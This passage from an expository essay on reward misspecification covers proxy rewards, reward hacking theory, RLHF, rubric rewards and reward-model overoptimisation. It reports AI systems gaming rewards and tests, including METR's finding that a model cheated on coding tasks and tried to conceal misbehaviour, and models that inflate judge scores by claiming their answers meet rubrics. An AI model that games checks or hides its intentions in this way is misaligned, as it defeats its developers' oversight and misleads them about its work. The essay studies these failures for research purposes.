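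*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement. The result fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line, as they always do when there are only two policies. A second reward can then only rank the policies in the same order as the first, reverse that order, or tie them, which gives no basis for choosing between them.

A safe proxy may exist without the designer having found it. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the proxy reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined. The written reward is the same in both cases,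 so a designer cannot tell whether it is safe by inspecting it alone.

### What a designer must know to call a proxy safe

Whether a proxy is safe also depends on which policies the learner can reach. Suppose the cleaning robot can either clean thoroughly every time or choose at random between a quick clean and hiding the dirt. Every mixture of the last two has a proxy return of 6 and a true return of at most 6, while thorough cleaning scores 10 on both, so the proxy is unhackable. If the robot can instead mix thorough cleaning with hiding the dirt, the proxy is hackable.

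To show that a proxy is safe in this sense, a designer must know which policies the learner can reach and how the true reward ranks them. Knowing the solution, which is all the sceptic asks of the designer, isn't enough here. Both rewards rank thorough cleaning highest, but a designer who knows only this can't tell whether the proxy could lead a learner from a quick clean to something worse.

The designer doesn't necessarily need the solution either. If someone takes away the rug, only thorough and quick cleaning remain, and the two rewards agree on every mixture of them. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting what the learner can do, as well as how hard it optimises the proxy. For most real learners, though, nobody can describe the reachable policies precisely. A neural network may be unable to represent every stochastic policy, and their paper describes such restricted infinite sets only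 through examples.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal even if the difference in true return is tiny, or if training would never lead to either policy. It also counts policies that do badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it does no harm if the proxy fails to reward that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive and argues that a good one should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that are clearly unrelated to the task.

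This criticism seems right. Almost every written reward is hackable by this definition, so calling a reward hackable does little to predict whether it will cause trouble. But the theorem still shows that a designer cannot guarantee safety in general just by making a proxy close to the true reward.

Testing the reward in a simulator gives evidence about the policies that training actually finds, but the simulator has a similar problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* holds the reward fixed and compares two models of how the environment responds to actions. It proves that if the models rank a large set of policies differently, and neither ranks them all as equal, then they rank at least one pair in opposite orders. Even with a correct reward, a slightly wrong simulator can therefore favour a policy that does worse in reality.

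### More capable learners and faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when learners get better at maximising a faulty reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, Covid restrictions and insulin treatment, and for the Atari game Riverraid. Some gave the objectives the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured traffic only near the point where cars merge.

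In one study, researchers trained agents on nine proxy rewards, using neural networks of different sizes. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. The researchers then judged the agents by separate rewards that they treated as true. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of these cases, the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour at a certain network size.

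In one simulation, a car had to join a busy motorway. The true objective was mainly a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and never merged.

Staying parked earns a higher reward because it keeps the average speed higher, even though the car's passengers never arrive. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and a 21st is parked. If the parked car merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second. If it stays parked, the average is (20 × 30 + 0) / 21, or about 28.6.

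A designer could easily have failed to foresee the danger, because the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, especially early in training. Speed and journey time usually improve together, but that correlation is weak evidence about unusual policies that raise speed without shortening journeys.

The count of five depends partly on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Agents with larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive overall. At the study's prices, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. Many patients would pay more for the safer treatment,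 although some could not afford it.

Greater capability was not always harmful. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better under this proxy and also scored more game points. With another Riverraid proxy, a larger network did no harm, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward. The networks were tiny by present standards, so the study shows that sudden changes can occur but not when to expect them in other systems.

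### Language models and the tests that score them

When language models write software, developers often reward them for passing tests, as in many of the projects Masud and colleagues reviewed. A model that gets a passing result without solving the problem can then receive the same reward as one that solves it.

In tests in June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same testing software. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows.

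METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

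| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The highest estimate is far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

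The test results in this evaluation were not used as a training reward, so the figures don't show how often OpenAI's training had rewarded similar behaviour, or whether training caused it. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Measuring the problem during training would require the developer's records of rewarded attempts and a reliable way to tell real solutions from false ones.

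The figures are still relevant to reward design because the estimate is about 24 times higher when cheating runs are counted as successes than when they are counted as failures. An automatic reward based only on the recorded result would also count them as successes, and training would then make cheating more likely.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that it did not change any conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

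### What a patch presupposes

People who train agents can reply that they find and fix such failures. The researchers could correct the boat's reward by basing it on progress towards the finish, without knowing the fastest route. If a trial run in a simulator takes few resources and does no harm, training an agent is a sensible way to discover what a reward favours. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) observes that the many known examples have typically involved benign behaviour.

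Every repair still requires some knowledge or resource, though what is needed can be quite different from one repair to another. For cases like the boat race, OpenAI suggested imitating human players, asking people to judge the agent's behaviour, or inferring a reward from many similar games.

| Repair | What it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Pay for finishing the boat race | A way to measure progress and recognise the finish |
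| Imitate human players | People who can do the task |
| Ask people to judge the behaviour | Judges who can tell good behaviour from bad |
| Infer a reward from similar games | Similar tasks with sound rewards |
| Correct the reference point on the brick | Someone who notices the flipping and finds its cause |
| Start the robot partway through successful attempts | A person or program that can already do at least part of the task |

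The last repair comes closest to what the sceptic describes. Popov and colleagues found that rewarding only stacked bricks was enough when they started the arm at points along a previously trained controller's path. All the agents then learned to stack within a million steps. This avoids the faults of a shaped reward, but a task nobody has solved may have no successful path to start from.

To start the arm with the brick already in its grip, a designer only needs to know that grasping comes before stacking. Starting this way did not help when the only reward was for stacked bricks, but it helped some agents learn the full task when the arm also received a reward for grasping.

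Designers can also try to detect bad behaviour without measuring the true reward. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors, each using a different measure of how far a new policy differed from a trusted one that people had found acceptable, though not necessarily the best. The chance that a detector gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one ranged from 45% to 89%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Each detector did badly on at least one task.

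This kind of detector needs only an acceptable solution, not an optimal one. But on an unsolved task, it could reject an excellent policy for being unfamiliar, as a human judge might.

Proofs about repaired rewards can also cover only a few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies, the repaired reward's own optimal policy and a reference policy. If the repaired reward ranks its optimal policy above the reference, that policy is at least as good as the reference under the true reward. The result doesn't cover other policies that an imperfect learner might reach.

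Repeated patching also changes which faults remain. Suppose a reward has 50 obvious faults and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers find 90% of the obvious faults but only 10% of the subtle ones. After they fix what they found, 5 obvious faults and 45 subtle ones are left. The total has only halved, and 90% of the remaining faults are subtle, up from 50%.

METR was reassured that people had detected the language model GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and trying to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggests that they would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR might be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since training could have made them better at evading detection. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could encourage the model to hide its intentions.

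### What collected cases cannot show about frequency

A failure rate can't be calculated from a list of failures, because the list leaves out the number of attempts. Sixty published cases would be alarming if researchers had trained 600 agents, but much less so if they had trained 600,000. People are also more likely to report an agent that drives a boat in circles than one that works as planned or fails in a dull way. But unnoticed failures don't get published, so the lists could make such failures look either more or less common than they are.

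The more systematic studies don't settle the question either. Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote faulty rewards, so their five failures in nine don't show how often rewards fail when designers believe them to be right. Popov and colleagues describe three kinds of unexpected behaviour but do not say how many rewards they tried. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, at least with reward models learned from human judgement. They gave no count, however, and agents can over-optimise those models too.

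To estimate how often rewards produce unintended behaviour, researchers would have to record every reward that a group of designers trained an agent on, then check all the agents independently. That includes agents that score well, since the humanoids in BIRD scored well with unnatural gaits. Booth and colleagues came close to this when they checked the rewards of all 30 experts in Hungry Thirsty, but they could do so because the grid was small enough to calculate the optimal policy.

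## Experiments that learn the objective from human judgement

For most tasks, nobody can calculate the optimal policy as Booth and colleagues did for their grid, but a person may still be able to watch two attempts and tell which is better. An algorithm can then fit a reward function to many of these judgements, so the designer needs to recognise good behaviour but doesn't have to describe it in a formula.

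### Learning a backflip from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this approach to train neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time. An agent learned by ordinary reinforcement learning from the current reward model. The system showed a person pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The system also adjusted the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

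The reward model estimates a reward $\hat r$ for each observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. The probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ depends on the total for each clip:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

If the predicted rewards for two clips total 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1)$, or about 73%. If the person chooses the second clip, training raises that clip's total and lowers the other's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the prediction never exceeds 95%.

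In a 2017 paper, researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour. They thought it was unclear how anyone could write a reward for this behaviour. But *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-coded reward, which it credits to the 2017 paper, that increased with the number of backflips in a given time.

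*Preference Transformer* (2023) covers a harder task, in which a robot must do a double backflip on each jump. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned. An agent learned the task from 300 comparisons, while one whose reward model scored each step separately failed. The person comparing clips only had to count the turns, and did not need to know how the robot should move its joints.

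People's answers can also guide the learner. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. The people comparing clips tended to prefer any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their preferences did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's real score. Results on other games were mixed. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

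When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the task. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies. Someone who compares clips throughout training can mark down such behaviour without having foreseen it, as long as they notice it.

### Rubrics as rewards

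Comparisons later became a standard way to train language models to follow instructions. More recently, developers have also used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A second language model, called the judge, checks the answer against each criterion. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*, one version of the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

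where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. In another version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that rubrics can also supplement automatic checks, because a correct final answer does not show whether the reasoning was good.

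Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical questions and tested them on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with scoring rubrics written by physicians. A language model wrote most of the training rubrics, sometimes with access to a reference answer.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, without a rubric | 31.7% |
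| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

One of their sample rubrics includes the answer itself. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends a cautious first dose of about 150, and the rubric lists recommending that dose as an essential criterion. The sceptic is right about this rubric, because its writer had to know the answer.

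Rubrics written without reference answers still provided about two-thirds of the improvement over scoring by overall impression (8.1 of 12 percentage points). This is encouraging for tasks with no known answer, but the language model that wrote the rubrics had probably learned a lot of medicine from its training text.

Gunjal and colleagues also left out the criteria that describe errors to avoid, and the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that useful criteria of this kind are hard for a model to write because it has to anticipate how answers will go wrong.

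### Treating the written reward as evidence

In inverse reward design, introduced in the opening section, the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalise this by assuming that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind.

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, and $w$ a candidate for the weights they really intended. Let $\tilde M$ be the environment they had in mind, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces there, such as the number of grass cells a robot crosses. By Bayes' rule,

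$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the candidate's probability before the agent sees the written reward, and $\beta$ is higher for a more reliable designer. $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. A candidate therefore becomes more probable if the written reward leads to behaviour that scores higher under that candidate than the behaviour the alternatives would have produced.

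Suppose a robot can reach its target in the training environment by crossing either three cells of grass or five of dirt. Each dirt cell carries a penalty of 1, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to a true penalty of 1 or 3 for a grass cell. The designer has two possible rewards to choose from, one that sends the robot over the grass and one that sends it over the dirt, and chooses the second.

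If the penalty for grass is 3, the dirt route is worth −5 and the grass route −9. With $\beta = 1$, the chance that the designer would write the reward they did is $e^{-5}/(e^{-5}+e^{-9})$, or 98%. If the penalty is 1, the grass route is worth −3 and the chance is 12%. The robot should therefore be about 89% confident that the penalty is 3.

Suppose the robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. Neither training route crosses lava, so the designer was equally likely to write the same reward whether a lava cell is truly worth −10 or +10. If the robot assigned these two values equal probability beforehand, it still does, whatever number the written reward gives lava.

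The robot can take a shortcut over two lava cells or a detour over six dirt cells. The shortcut is worth −20 or +20, averaging 0, while the detour is worth −6. A robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the route with the best worst case, so it compares −20 with −6 and takes the detour.

In the simulations, robots that planned this way avoided lava much more reliably than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the designer had not given the robot a way to identify lava. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to classify each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

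The designer did not have to foresee lava, but the robot needed information about which environments the designer had considered and a set of candidate rewards that included the true reward or something close to it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot's caution would make it avoid an unforeseen pot of gold as well as unforeseen lava. On an unsolved task, this could rule out the best solution. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure, which again requires someone who can recognise what is good.

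### Different rewards that fit the same judgements

Comparisons also leave the reward partly undetermined. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the totals for two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preferences do not change. But the optimal policy can change if the agent can end an episode. In Murphy's corridor, an agent that enters the goal from cell 3 would now receive 2, while one that wandered forever would receive at least 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

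Christiano and colleagues avoided this difficulty by removing early endings from their tasks, though their reason was that the agent can learn about the task from when an episode ends. For example, if an episode stops whenever a robot falls over, the agent can learn about falling without any human feedback.

Comparisons provide some information about the scale of the rewards. Doubling the clips' total rewards from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the predicted preference for the first clip from 73% to 88%. If people chose the first clip 73% of the time, the smaller rewards would fit better. But this works only if people make mistakes in the way the formula assumes.

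More comparisons can settle some of these questions, but there will always be behaviour that nobody has compared. The reward model still scores that behaviour, and a learner searching for high scores may find cases where the score is much too high.

### Optimising a learned reward too hard

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when this search continues. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first, then fell with enough optimisation.

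One way to optimise is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score from the smaller reward model. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the resulting distribution of answers has moved from the original. For this method, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding formula was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the first formula gives:

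| Number of answers generated | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers therefore gives a worse result than choosing from 16. Gao and colleagues based the formula on data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

Simple random error does not explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then the true score rises, on average, by half of any improvement in the reward model's score. More optimisation would have diminishing returns but would not make answers worse. The true score can fall only if the reward model's errors are of a different kind, for example if they are larger for unusual answers.

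Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. Penalising the language model for moving far from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model on comparisons without using a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the average gain in true reward is at most

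$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, and more data raises it only slowly. With $p = 1$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by about 37%.

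Their experiments also showed that gains grew very slowly over this range of comparisons. A $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fitted well, but in some settings a $\log M$ curve fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain. As in the earlier study, a large reward model took the place of people.

### Gaming a rubric

Rubric-based rewards can go wrong because the judge applies the rubric badly or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two by having three stronger AI judges re-mark the answers. They measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three stronger judges rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions with a weak training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

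The stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics omitted. After a model was trained with it on medical questions, the three judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's for 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's for 78% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

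Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out. They trained only once in each setting, so they could not measure how much the results varied between runs.

Adding up the criteria can also give a worse answer a higher score. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and one of them is telling a parent to take a baby to hospital. An answer that omits this but meets two more of the routine criteria scores higher than one that includes it.

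*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this with medical questions. Training on summed criteria raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The proposed remedy divides the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as one for delaying urgent care, that removes the credit. This raised the rubric score to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, which is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. An AI judge rather than a physician decided whether the answers met the criteria.

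In the same study, the researchers found a way to detect the fault before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while removing the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing changed it by about 1 point. A designer could tell from these results that the reward was wrong without knowing the ideal answer to any of the cases.

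Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the model cannot keep optimising for the same list. Both can reduce exploitation, but neither ensures that the criteria cover everything that matters.

### When the judge cannot see what matters

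Paul Christiano has described a case in which even a more capable judge could fail. A program has to draw an original picture, but it copies an existing one with a few changes. The judge might have to compare the result with every picture in existence to check that it is original, while the program only has to look at the one it copies.

Christiano says this kind of supervision requires a judge who is better informed than the learner about what is good. He assumes for the sake of argument that the judge is smarter than the learner, but this may not be enough, because the learner may know something about how it chose its action that the judge does not. In the picture example, the learner knows where the picture came from.

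Checking for copying would be easy if the judge could see which picture the program had looked at. But the program may have memorised the picture during training, leaving no act of copying to observe. Christiano suggests training the learner to explain its work in a way that helps the judge, though an honest explanation can lower the learner's reward.

In a debate, a second program could earn a reward for providing the missing information by finding the original picture. The judge would then only have to compare two pictures. This helps only if the second program can find the original and the judge can understand the argument.

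There is some evidence that rubrics, a simpler kind of help, improve judgement. Gunjal and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of medical answers, one that practitioners had approved and one that the researchers had altered. Rubrics made judges of every size more likely to prefer the approved answer, and smaller judges benefited most. Rubrics written without reference answers also helped, but less.

Help given to a judge can also draw attention away from what matters, as the rubrics did for the three judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models gained marks simply by claiming that their answers were correct or met the rubric. The scores fell when a judge marked the suspicious answers again with instructions not to reward such claims and to quote supporting text.

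### How far recognition can replace a known solution

A judge can guide training without knowing the solution when good behaviour is easy to recognise, as with the backflip. The judge did not need to know how to control the robot, and could correct mistakes that nobody had predicted. The medical rubrics required more knowledge. A judge without the reference answer could still improve a model, but the model improved more when the judge had the answer.

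The learner also has to produce good answers for people to recognise. In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model, knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, so the best estimate for an answer nobody has compared is that it is average. Real reward models can generalise between similar answers, and a learner can improve in stages as people compare its latest attempts. It may therefore reach a solution that was not among its first attempts, as long as people can tell which intermediate attempts are better.

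At some point, human judges may no longer be able to tell which of two behaviours is better. A casual chess player could help train a beginner program by preferring games in which it doesn't give away its queen. Once the program played better than the judge, the judge might mistake a good sacrifice for a blunder and train the program not to make it. In chess, a designer can avoid this by rewarding wins, but a medical researcher comparing two plans for an untried treatment may have to wait years for a result.
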